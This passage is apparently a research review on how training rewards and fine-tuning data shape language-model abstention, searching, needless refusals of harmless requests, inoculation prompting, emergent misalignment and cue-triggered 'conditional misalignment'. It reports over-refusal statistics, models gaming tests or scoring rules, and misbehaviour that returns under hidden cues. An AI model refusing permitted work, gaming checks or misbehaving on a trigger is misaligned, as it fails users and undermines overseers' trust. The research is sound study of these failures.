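Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 replaced 9.7 points of answers with abstentions, and about 63 per cent of those answers had been correct. This fits the rule well, because the model should have stopped giving answers with a 50 to 75 per cent chance of being correct. The change from −0.5 to 0 fits less well, because only about 13 per cent of the answers lost were correct. The model had therefore been making guesses that even the lower threshold did not justify.

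Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 works best. But their main measure subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, which is what the ternary rule rewards. If it subtracted three points for each wrong answer, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score higher. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the size of this reward controls the trade-off, and that moderate rewards reduce wrong answers with little loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

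Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, had less success with the ternary rule. The rule reduced Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers on their main test from 23.0 to 11.9 per cent, and the model abstained on 83 per cent of questions. Early in training, many of GRPO's groups of answers contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and abstaining always earns the higher reward in such a group. If the model comes to abstain every time, all the rewards are equal and learning stops. When trained with the smallest batches, Llama3.1-8B quickly came to abstain on every question.

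Their alternative, KARL, uses each group of answers to estimate whether the model can answer correctly. It penalises abstaining as much as a wrong answer if at least one answer in the group is correct, and rewards abstaining if none is.

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, ternary rule | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
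| Qwen2.5-7B, ternary rule | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

Whether KARL is an improvement depends on the penalty for an error. With a penalty of 1, it is slightly ahead for Llama and behind for Qwen. With a penalty of 3, it is behind for both.

One correct answer is weak evidence that a model knows the answer. If a model is right one time in ten, a group of eight answers will include a correct one 57 per cent of the time, and the reward then encourages guessing. *REIN* (2026) uses a similar test and acknowledges that the result depends on the current model, the number of answers and how the model generates them.

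To keep the model from abstaining too soon, KARL begins with a stage in which half the questions earn a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. When Gao and colleagues used this reward for all the questions in that stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again. The second stage then had no abstentions to reward, much as a dog that has stopped searching cannot find out that explosives have returned.

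### How penalties can silence correct answers

A penalty for wrong answers to hard questions can also make a model stop answering easy ones. Suppose the policy learner with a cue weight and a context weight faces equal numbers of easy questions, which it has a 0.9 chance of answering correctly, and hard ones, where the chance is 0.2. The cue is an internal signal present only for easy questions. With a penalty of 3, the average reward for answering is 0.6 on easy questions and −2.2 on hard ones. If both weights start at zero, the first gradient is 0.075 for the cue weight and −0.2 for the context weight. Their sum falls, so the learner becomes less likely to answer even the easy questions. It recovers once the cue weight has grown enough, but a learner that has almost stopped answering gets little feedback.

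Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions chosen so that answering all of them would lose points. They tested it on 500 new easy questions. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering one fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time. In a comparison run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model kept answering the easy ones. All three repetitions gave the same result.

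Developers usually add a term that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, but the term did not prevent the collapse into abstaining. Both the pull and the reward gradient are proportional to the probability of answering multiplied by the probability of abstaining, so both shrink as the model stops answering. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, also collapsed by the tenth step in its single run. It abstained on nearly every question for about 6,000 steps, then resumed answering many of the easy ones.

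GRPO also cancels the effect of a larger penalty when answers are rare. Suppose that one answer in a group of 16 is wrong and the other 15 are abstentions. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which grows in proportion to the penalty, so the wrong answer has an advantage of −3.87 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A lone correct answer has an advantage of +3.87. The model therefore learns as if the penalty were 1, and its threshold for answering becomes 0.5 whatever the developer intended.

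Che and colleagues tested only short factual questions and models from one family, and they made each model decide with its first token whether to answer or refuse. The collapse also happens only if answering every question loses points on average. Che and colleagues suggest that this may not have been true of the training data in more successful experiments, such as those of Wei and colleagues.

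### Paying only for the final answer

When a model doesn't know an answer, searching for it is better than guessing or abstaining. Suppose that searching raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.90 to 0.92 when the model already knows the answer, and from 0.2 to 0.6 when it doesn't. If the reward depends only on the final answer, searching raises the expected reward in both cases. Training also doesn't discourage searches that make no difference, because a correct answer earns the same reward after five searches as after none.

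In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with this kind of reward. By step 50, it was searching on almost every question. The share of its searches made after it had already found enough evidence rose throughout training, to about half.

Searching can also lead a model to answer questions that have no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup. A search tool raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent. But with the tool, the models correctly declined to answer only 47.7 per cent of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7 per cent without it. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of this fall, as its rate dropped from 60.8 to 27.5 per cent.

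As Xie and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini search more often, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, but it kept getting worse at abstaining. Models abstained more when the search results contained evidence that a question had no answer.

### Rewards and penalties for individual searches

In the example above, subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each search would solve the problem. A search that improved the chance of a correct answer by 0.02 would then lower the expected reward, but one that improved it by 0.4 would still raise the expected reward. With a penalty of 0.5, every search would lower it.

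In practice, the right penalty for searching is hard to find and may change. When Tang and colleagues applied a fixed penalty, the model searched much less, its accuracy was lower than without the penalty, and training collapsed around step 250. They also found that the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7 to 24.3 per cent between steps 100 and 300, so a search it needs early in training may be unnecessary later.

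In *HiPRAG*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judged each step of a model's reasoning separately. They tested whether a search was needless by giving the model the search query as a question and checking whether it gave the same answer without searching. They counted a missed search if the model made a false statement without searching. This probably overcounts missed searches, because searching would not fix every error in reasoning. The model received a bonus for its share of good steps, but only if its final answer was correct and in the required format.

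The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-3B. It gives needless searches as a percentage of the steps with a search, and missed searches as a percentage of the steps without one.

| What earned a reward | Correct answers | Needless searches | Missed searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer and format only | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Also avoiding needless searches | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Also avoiding missed searches | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
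| Also avoiding both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Discouraging only needless searches reduced them by 1.2 percentage points but raised missed searches by 5.2 points, and accuracy fell slightly. The full bonus worked better because it also gave the model a reason to search when it was about to make a mistake. With Qwen2.5-7B and GRPO, the full bonus reduced needless searches from 5.2 to 2.3 per cent and missed searches from 43.3 to 32.6 per cent. Wu and colleagues also compare the 2.3 per cent with a rate of over 27 per cent, but that rate comes from earlier work, so 5.2 per cent is the fairer comparison.

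Tang and colleagues instead had the model attempt each training question both with and without search. If it succeeded at least twice without searching, they penalised every search on that question. If it succeeded only with search, they penalised only searches beyond the smallest number that had led to a correct answer. They applied no penalty in unclear cases or to wrong answers, and they introduced penalties only after the model had learned to search well. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy was 45.8 per cent with this delay and 40.9 per cent with penalties from the start.

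They compared their method, SAAS, with HiPRAG and an earlier method using Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Correct answers | Searches per question | Needless searching on questions the model knew | Searches after enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, which rewards the final answer | 42.9% | 1.25 | 82.8% | 18.9% |
| HiPRAG | 49.8% | 2.19 | 100% | 19.5% |
| SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 | 45.9% | 6.3% |

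HiPRAG's 100 per cent is hard to reconcile with the 2.3 per cent that Wu and colleagues reported. One study judged whole questions and the other judged individual queries, but that difference probably does not explain the whole gap, because a model that can answer a simple question from memory can usually answer the query it would search for.

SAAS clearly searched less, but Tang and colleagues do not report how many necessary searches it missed. On one of the seven question sets, it answered 47.8 per cent correctly, compared with 56.0 per cent for HiPRAG, perhaps because it had become too reluctant to search. It did better than HiPRAG on three other sets.

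A developer may want to encourage more searching on tasks that call for it. *LexiHorizon* (2026) adds a bonus for each search, up to 30, but only if the final answer earns some credit, so a model gains nothing by searching repeatedly and then answering wrongly. However, a correct answer earns about 0.90 after one search and 1.04 after 30, so the bonus still rewards needless searches on questions that the model gets right.

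### Whether the model can detect what it knows

A penalty for searching can limit searches to unknown questions only if the model can tell them from known ones. If it cannot, and the two kinds in the earlier example are equally common, it can respond only to the average benefit of searching, 0.21. It then does best by always searching if the penalty is 0.1 and never searching if the penalty is 0.3, even though searching has a benefit of 0.4 on half the questions. No penalty makes it search only on the unknown questions. Similarly, penalties for wrong answers can change how often such a model answers but cannot make it choose the right questions to answer.

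*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) measured how well models' confidence separates their correct answers from their wrong ones. Four models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence, then decided whether to stand by each answer or abstain. The chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one was between 0.51 and 0.68, depending on the model, the test and the rating scale. Random guessing would give 0.5. The probability that the model assigned to its chosen option, which a program can read directly, separated correct from wrong answers better, at 0.62 to 0.80.

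All four models abstained more often after wrong answers than after correct ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points, so the cue was available to them but often weak. Stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would stand by its answer than of whether the answer was correct. A developer who uses stated confidence to decide which answers to trust may therefore be selecting for the model's readiness to stand by an answer.

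Che and colleagues propose training the cue itself. Their model answers every question during training and also produces a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, which earns

1 − (*Y* − *c*)²

where *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model does best on average by reporting its true chance of being right. The developer applies the threshold λ/(1 + λ) only when people use the model, so training never rewards silence.

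This reward can favour deliberately wrong answers. A model with a 40 per cent chance of being right earns 0.76 on average if it tries to answer correctly and reports a confidence of 0.4, but it could earn 1 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting 0. Adding 2 points for each correct answer raises the average reward for the honest attempt to 1.56 and leaves the reward for the deliberate error at 1.

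When Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in this way, its confidence passed the threshold on 78 to 81 per cent of questions, up from 47 per cent, and its accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent. They read the confidence from the model's internal activity with a simple trained formula. The method has not been tested with confidence that the model states in words, which is the only kind outsiders can obtain from many commercial models.

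## Language models that respond to the wording of a request

A model deciding whether to answer or abstain has only a weak signal of what it knows. When it decides whether to refuse a request or whether to write code, the cue is usually in the request, along with its phrasing and formatting. If a phrasing appeared in training mostly with the behaviour, the model may respond to the phrasing instead of the cue.

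Most of the evidence for this comes from models trained by imitation rather than reward. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give a model example requests with example answers and adjust it to make those answers more likely. They tend to collect many examples of a behaviour they want, such as refusing, and few examples of similar requests where that behaviour would be wrong.

### What imitation shares with reward

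Suppose the policy learner described earlier either refuses or helps. It has a cue weight for harmful intent and a context weight for wording, both starting at zero, and *p* is its probability of refusing. An example of a refusal changes the weight of every feature in the request by

step size × (1 − *p*)

A reward of 1 for refusing would make the same change if the baseline were zero. If every example is a refusal of a harmful request with the same wording, the two weights rise together, as in the earlier example, and the learner also learns to refuse most harmless requests with that wording.

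In contrast cases, withholding reward has no average effect on this learner, but imitating an example of a helpful answer lowers each weight by *p* times the step size, so the developer needs no penalty. This works only if the example contains the wording, because helpful answers to requests without it do not change the wording's weight, no matter how many the developer adds.

Experiments on imitation can therefore show which features gain influence when training does not distinguish between them, and rewards would probably strengthen the same features. These experiments are less useful for predicting how later rewards would correct a model that relies on the wrong feature, because rewards can only act on answers the model itself produces.

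### A model that rejected true inventions

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied the model Tülu 3. The Allen Institute for AI has published the model's fine-tuning data, which contains about 940,000 prompts. Developers assemble such data from separate sets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. In **chunky post-training**, a model also learns unintended patterns because a chunk happens to pair a behaviour with some incidental feature.

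One of Tülu 3's training sets has about 11,000 prompts and teaches the model to contradict users who are mistaken. About 250 of these prompts ask when someone invented something they did not invent. One asks when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the example answer says that he did not. After training, Tülu 3 also rejected true attributions phrased this way. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he hadn't.

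To find out whether the 250 examples caused this error, Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of them and of correctly answered questions about true inventions. Either removing false attributions or adding true ones reduced the error. The true attributions acted as contrast cases, like the silent periods in the pigeons' training. Every version still rejected more than 90 per cent of false attributions, as the developers wanted. Leaving out the larger set also made models less likely to reject true inventions, which suggests that the 250 examples built on a more general habit of contradicting people.

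### Mathematical formatting and formal words

Another of Tülu 3's sets contains mathematics problems and makes up 6.8 per cent of the data. LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, appears in 23 per cent of its prompts, compared with 0.07 per cent in the other mathematics sets. About 65 per cent of its answers use sympy, a Python tool for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so when it imitates these answers it invents the tool's output.

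Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to problems from another source without changing their meaning. Tülu 3 then used sympy 50 per cent more often and solved fewer problems, because it made up the sympy output and often got it wrong.

Formal vocabulary had a similar effect. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85 per cent of those uses are in one set of programming exercises. Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions about language with unrequested code.

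Changing the format of a question might make it harder, so in a related test Murray and colleagues included a second model, Qwen2-7B, which had different training data. They rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which call for very short answers. Tülu 3's answers became about 70 per cent shorter and its accuracy fell by 14 per cent, while Qwen2-7B hardly changed.

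### Searching for failures

Developers can't test for a trigger that they have not thought of. Murray and colleagues built a search tool, SURF, that needs only a written description of a type of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. It draws on a pool of prompt features taken from Tülu 3's data, such as "the query is in Russian", and works as follows:

1. A language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five features from the pool.
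2. The model under test answers them, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails.
3. The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each feature a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that contain it.
4. The next round draws features in proportion to their weights, and the search continues until the scores stop rising.

A feature found in kept prompts that scored 90, 80 and 70 would have a weight of 240, and one found only in the first would have a weight of 90. The search therefore concentrates on combinations that cause problems. The table gives, for each model, the share of 75 final outputs that showed the failure.

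| Model | Unnecessary code | Contradicting a correct user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15% | 39% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 12% | 13% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 4% | 13% | 100% |
| Tülu 3 | 47% | 85% | 97% |

Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 searches of up to 20 rounds each, which could produce as many as 108,000 prompts, and the table covers only 75 of the worst results. A figure of 100 per cent means that they found at least 75 harmless requests that GPT-5.1 refused. The figures do not measure how often users make such requests, so they are not failure rates in ordinary use.

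The failures were repeatable, however. When Murray and colleagues reworded the leading prompts and sampled many answers to each, the models still typically failed tens of per cent of the time. The Claude models failed much less often when given Anthropic's published system prompts, so people using Anthropic's chatbot would probably see fewer failures.

Whether Haiku 4.5 rejects a correct sum can depend on how the question is worded. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", it said that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Murray and colleagues then asked it about 2+5=7 in dozens of ways, 20 times each. It always said no to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never said no to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" The researchers found no clear rule behind this, and Anthropic has not published the training data that might explain it.

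### Tracing a failure to the training data

For Tülu 3, whose data are public, a second tool called TURF looks for the source of a failure. In preparation, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every training answer. A program then sorts the descriptions of prompts into 25,000 groups with similar meanings. Given a bad answer, the tool takes these steps:

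1. It describes the answer and picks out the features most responsible for the failure, such as "provides extensive code examples".
2. For each of these features, it finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers.
3. It looks up the prompts that produced those answers and counts how often each group of prompt descriptions appears.
4. Among the features of the prompt that failed, it names the one with the highest count as the likely trigger.

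For the unwanted code, formal vocabulary had a count of 831 out of 1,000. This count leaves out how common formal vocabulary is among prompts that did not lead to code, so it does not measure contingency. A feature that was common throughout the data could also score highly. The tool therefore identifies a possible cause, and confirming it takes an experiment like the one with the inventions.

### What later training did to these associations

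After supervised fine-tuning, Tülu 3's developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with rewards for answers that a program could check. They released a version from each stage, so Murray and colleagues could measure how three learned associations changed between stages. One was a tendency to give very short answers in Malay and Indonesian. Later training generally did not remove the associations, but it strengthened some and weakened others in ways the researchers could not predict.

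A reward for correct answers does little to encourage a model to lengthen a short answer that is already right. It is more surprising that the sympy habit persisted through reinforcement learning on mathematics, since it led the model to give wrong answers. All three sizes of Tülu 3, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, learned the associations that Murray and colleagues measured, the smallest most consistently.

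### Alarming words in harmless requests

Needless refusals are the best-studied case of a model responding to wording. In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). They made small changes to the wording to produce 200 questions with unsafe intent, such as how to kill a person. A model that responds to the word "kill" will treat both questions alike.

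Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38 per cent of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6 per cent. It refused a question about how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4 per cent of the safe questions and complied with only one of the unsafe ones.

The unsafe questions are essential, because a model that answers everything would score perfectly on the safe ones. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports that after Qwen3.5-27B was fine-tuned on a new style of refusal, it refused fewer of the safe questions than before, only 3.6 per cent, but its refusals of the unsafe ones also fell, from 59 to 17 per cent.

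In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless requests that eight open models refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, whereas replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. Similar substitutions in harmful requests also led models to answer more of them. Most of the refusals of harmless requests remained after the swap, so one word seldom accounts for them entirely.

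### Results for recent models

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, most at least a year old. The table shows some of their results on OR-Bench, a large collection of harmless requests that look harmful, along with some harmful ones.

| Model | Refused harmless requests | Gave harmful answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
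| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), so a model that refuses a lot is not necessarily safer. But the models differ in many other ways, so this does not show that a developer can reduce one kind of error in a given model without increasing the other.

The older tests of needless refusal are now largely too easy for current commercial models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that six of these models answered nearly all the requests in the classic sets of safe requests that resemble harmful ones. Jordan counted the models' own refusals separately from requests blocked by a provider's safety filter, because retraining a model would not change what the filter blocks. Anthropic reports that Opus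 5 has one of the lowest rates of needless refusal of any recent model. It says the filters on Claude Fable 5.1, released later, will continue to block some harmless uses as a precaution.

Jordan also took 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions, and rewrote them to request explanations of the same topics. The models always complied with 263 of the rewritten requests. In these cases, the models were evidently responding to the kind of material requested as well as the topic.

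The measured rate at which models refuse harmless requests depends heavily on the test. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this model refused 0.04 per cent of harmless requests that came with plenty of background. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 12 harmless prompts about biological research 91.7 per cent of the time. Models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon refused at most 0.6 per cent of the full set of biology prompts, which included riskier ones. Anthropic may have chosen to be cautious about biology, so the high figure need not mean that particular words triggered the refusals.

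*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 was asked to choose between a gamble and a sure option. On one task, 89 per cent of calls ended in refusal when the gamble came first, compared with 1 per cent when the sure option came first. Caution about the topic cannot explain this difference, because the topic was the same in both orders. The refusals came with a code from a safety filter that gave no reason, so it is unclear whether the order affected the model or only the filter.

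### Training on the contrast

The simplest remedy is to add harmless requests with helpful answers to the training data, but the earlier calculation suggests that these requests must share the wording of the harmful ones. To test this, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, had a language model remove only the harmful part of each harmful training request. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving them legally.

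They then trained copies of a version of Llama 3 that had lost most of its tendency to refuse, some on 248 of these matched requests and others on about 22,000 general ones. Xue and colleagues repeated the comparison using rewards from a rule that checked whether each response was harmful.

| Training | Harmless requests in the data | Refused hard look-alikes | Refused school mathematics | Complied with harmful requests |
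|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 16.83% | 0% | 85.71% |
| Imitation | general | 99.85% | 95.75% | 1.36% |
| Imitation | matched | 59.21% | 0.99% | 7.95% |
| Reward | general | 98.48% | 0% | 8.22% |
| Reward | matched | 57.09% | 0% | 25.33% |

The matched requests worked far better than the general ones, although there were about 90 times fewer of them. The results with rewards are the most direct evidence that both the problem and this remedy extend beyond imitation. But even with the remedy, the models refused more than half of the hard look-alikes. The remedy also raised compliance with harmful requests, by about 7 percentage points under imitation and 17 under reward. These figures are approximate because Xue and colleagues detected refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

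How often the model refused harmless requests depended on how closely they resembled the harmful ones. When Xue and colleagues trained by imitation with looser paraphrases, refusals of ordinary harmless questions rose from 21 per cent to between 55 and 60 per cent, while compliance with harmful requests fell from 8 per cent to about 4 per cent.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, followed models through training and found a similar link between the two kinds of error. As the models learned to refuse harmful requests, they also refused more of the harmless requests that resembled them. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the models processing both kinds of request in similar ways, so that an update that makes them more likely to refuse one request also makes them more likely to refuse similar ones.

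They therefore added a training stage before ordinary refusal training to push apart the model's internal representations of harmful requests and safe requests that resemble them. They compared this with adding the same 250 safe requests to the refusal training without the extra stage.

| Model | Training | Answered harmless OR-Bench requests | Responded safely to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
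| Qwen2.5-7B | refusals only | 34% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | look-alikes added | 53% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | separation first | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | refusals only | 59% | 93% |
| Llama-3-8B | look-alikes added | 59% | 91% |
| Llama-3-8B | separation first | 85% | 91% |

Separating the two kinds of request first let both models answer many more harmless requests and reduced safety by no more than 2 percentage points. The models did slightly worse on some tests of knowledge, and a judge rated their answers a little lower. The comparison also favours the separation stage, because that stage used 500 additional harmful requests and showed the look-alikes as often as the harmful ones, while in the simpler method the 250 look-alikes were a small fraction of more than 21,000 examples.

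The simpler method might work better with more look-alikes. *FalseReject* (2025) provides 16,000 of them with example answers. It reports that fine-tuning on these greatly reduced needless refusals in models that answer without first reasoning step by step, and substantially improved safety in models that do reason first.

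## Language models that tie a behaviour to the training prompt

Formal vocabulary accidentally became a trigger for Tülu 3's unwanted code, but in **inoculation prompting** developers create a trigger on purpose. When their training examples teach an unwanted trait along with a useful one, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave it out when people use the model. If the method works, the trait stays tied to the instruction, much as detection dogs' reluctance to search was limited to the path where they had never found explosives.

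### Capital letters without the Spanish

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, took school mathematics problems and rewrote every answer in Spanish and in capital letters. After GPT-4.1 was trained to imitate these answers, it used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated requests. The researchers then repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" before every problem, and left this sentence out of the test. The model now answered in English but still often used capitals. When the training instruction was to use capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

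Separating confounded features normally takes contrast cases, but here a one-sentence instruction was mostly enough. The separation was imperfect, because GPT-4.1 learned the capitals less well when the instruction asked for Spanish. A smaller Qwen model did not have this problem.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method independently, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, and tried it on four kinds of flawed training data. In one, every restaurant review that mentioned ambience had a high rating and every other review had a low one. Models trained on these reviews did badly when the researchers reversed the relationship. Asking the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambience recovered most of the lost accuracy.

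In another experiment, Qwen2-7B was trained to imitate programs that passed the one visible test by returning the expected answer and were otherwise useless. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it wrote correct programs more often after training than before, although it had trained only on these programs. It probably still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from them.

Small changes in wording could matter a lot. When one model was learning to agree with users' answers to arithmetic problems, right or wrong, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

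### Stopping a bad habit from spreading

Training a model on one narrow harmful behaviour can also change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this **emergent misalignment**.

Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example. With three different datasets, this almost completely stopped the narrow habit the models were trained on, such as writing insecure code, from spreading to other behaviour. One of the datasets contained only unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still showed the narrow habit when tested without the instruction.

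### Why asking for a trait can stop a model from learning it

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the training examples less surprising. When the prompt tells a model to speak Spanish, the model already assigns a high probability to a Spanish answer, so training on that answer changes the model little.

The imitating learner from the previous section shows how this could work. Here it has one weight for the training prompt and one general weight that is active with or without the prompt. Before training and without the prompt, it shows the unwanted trait 5 per cent of the time. Training continues until it shows the trait 95 per cent of the time. As before, each example changes both weights by the same amount.

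| Training prompt | Trait at the start of training | Trait at the end of training | Trait after training, without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| Irrelevant to the trait | 5% | 95% | 50% |
| Produces the trait half the time | 50% | 95% | 19% |
| Nearly always produces the trait | 95% | 95% | 5% |

In the bottom row, the case Tan and colleagues have in mind, the prompt already produces the trait, so the general weight does not change. With an irrelevant prompt, the learner has just as much to learn, but it ties half of what it learns to the prompt. A pigeon trained with a constant tone likewise splits what it learns between the tone and the box.

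Two experiments support the idea that a prompt's meaning matters. In the first, a prompt saying that the model's code often contained subtle errors prevented emergent misalignment, while a very similar prompt with no mention of errors did not. In the second, a model learned to use capitals when called Alice and Spanish when called Bob. Prompts that relied on this association worked as inoculation only after the model had learned it.

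Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that drew out a trait more strongly before training generally suppressed it better afterwards. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, no prompt made Qwen2-7B cheat before training, yet prompts that asked for cheating still suppressed it much better than unrelated ones. This result does not refute the explanation, because a prompt can make cheating far more likely without producing any in a limited sample. But a developer could not have chosen a prompt for that model by measuring how often each one made it cheat before training.

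### Conditionalization

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that some of the benefit of inoculation prompting comes from **conditionalization**, the process in the table's irrelevant-prompt row. In conditionalization, a model learns to show a trait mainly when some pattern from training, such as a fixed prompt, is present. Any fixed pattern can have this effect, whatever it means, and conditionalization can suppress useful traits as well as harmful ones when the pattern is absent.

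The researchers compared fixed inoculation prompts with irrelevant statements, such as a fact about Venus's rotation. They also tried many rephrasings of the inoculation prompt, which keep the request but vary the wording. The table shows how strong they judged the evidence to be in each of seven setups.

| What the training data taught | Irrelevant prompts suppressed a trait | Inoculation also suppressed the wanted trait | Rephrasing brought back the wanted trait |
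|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | strong | strong | strong |
| Spanish and capitals | no, the opposite | strong | strong |
| Bad medical advice | moderate | strong | strong |
| Insecure code | moderate | strong | strong |
| Answers that game a scoring rule | moderate | strong | strong |
| Programs that cheat on a test | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Hostile but persuasive replies on Reddit | moderate | moderate | inconclusive |

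For the medical advice, the insecure code and the scoring rule, the "wanted" trait is the narrow habit and the unwanted trait is emergent misalignment.

When the researchers wanted French without playfulness, rephrasing brought back the French and raised playfulness only slightly. In most other setups, the unwanted trait came back too. If inoculation worked only by making examples less surprising, varied wording would be just as effective as long as each version produced the trait equally well. The fixed wording therefore probably contributed to the original effect, although some of the rephrasings may have been weaker requests.

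Other results go against the claim. In the Spanish and capitals setup, irrelevant prompts made the traits spread more to new kinds of request. When Riché and Warncke added a useful habit, citing sources, to the medical and Reddit data, inoculation increased it instead of suppressing it. The results from the cheating programs were inconclusive. One of the inoculation prompts there described exactly what the data taught, leaving the model almost nothing to learn, good or bad. The models were small, and each point in the comparisons came from a single training run.

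Riché and Warncke think conditionalization explains only part of inoculation's effect. They conclude that when inoculation works well, it mainly affects the unwanted trait, and that the share of the effect due to conditionalization varies too much between setups to estimate.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) supports this more moderate view. In three models with 6.9 billion parameters, strong inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment from about 7 per cent to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent, and prompts that asked for the trait worked better than placebo prompts. Some of the protection remained even when the test included the inoculation prompt. If conditionalization were the only effect, the trait should have returned in full.

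### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that misbehaviour can also come to depend on cues that no developer chose. They call a model **conditionally misaligned** if it behaves well on standard test questions but badly when a prompt resembles its training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When poisonous recipes made up 20 per cent of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but it gave them 4.3 per cent of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. The rate was 8.7 per cent for a user bored on a fishing trip and zero for one bored on a road trip.

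The safe recipes served as contrast cases that tied the model's poisonous recipes to fish, just as silent periods without reward tie a bird's pecking to a tone. For a developer who wants no poison at all, adding safe recipes only makes the problem harder to find.

Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar result. The coding cue in this experiment was an instruction to give every answer as a Python string.

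| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers to standard questions | Misaligned answers with the coding cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Training on the helpful conversations after the insecure code, instead of mixing the two, led to fewer misaligned answers. After 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time with the coding cue, about ten times the rate without it.

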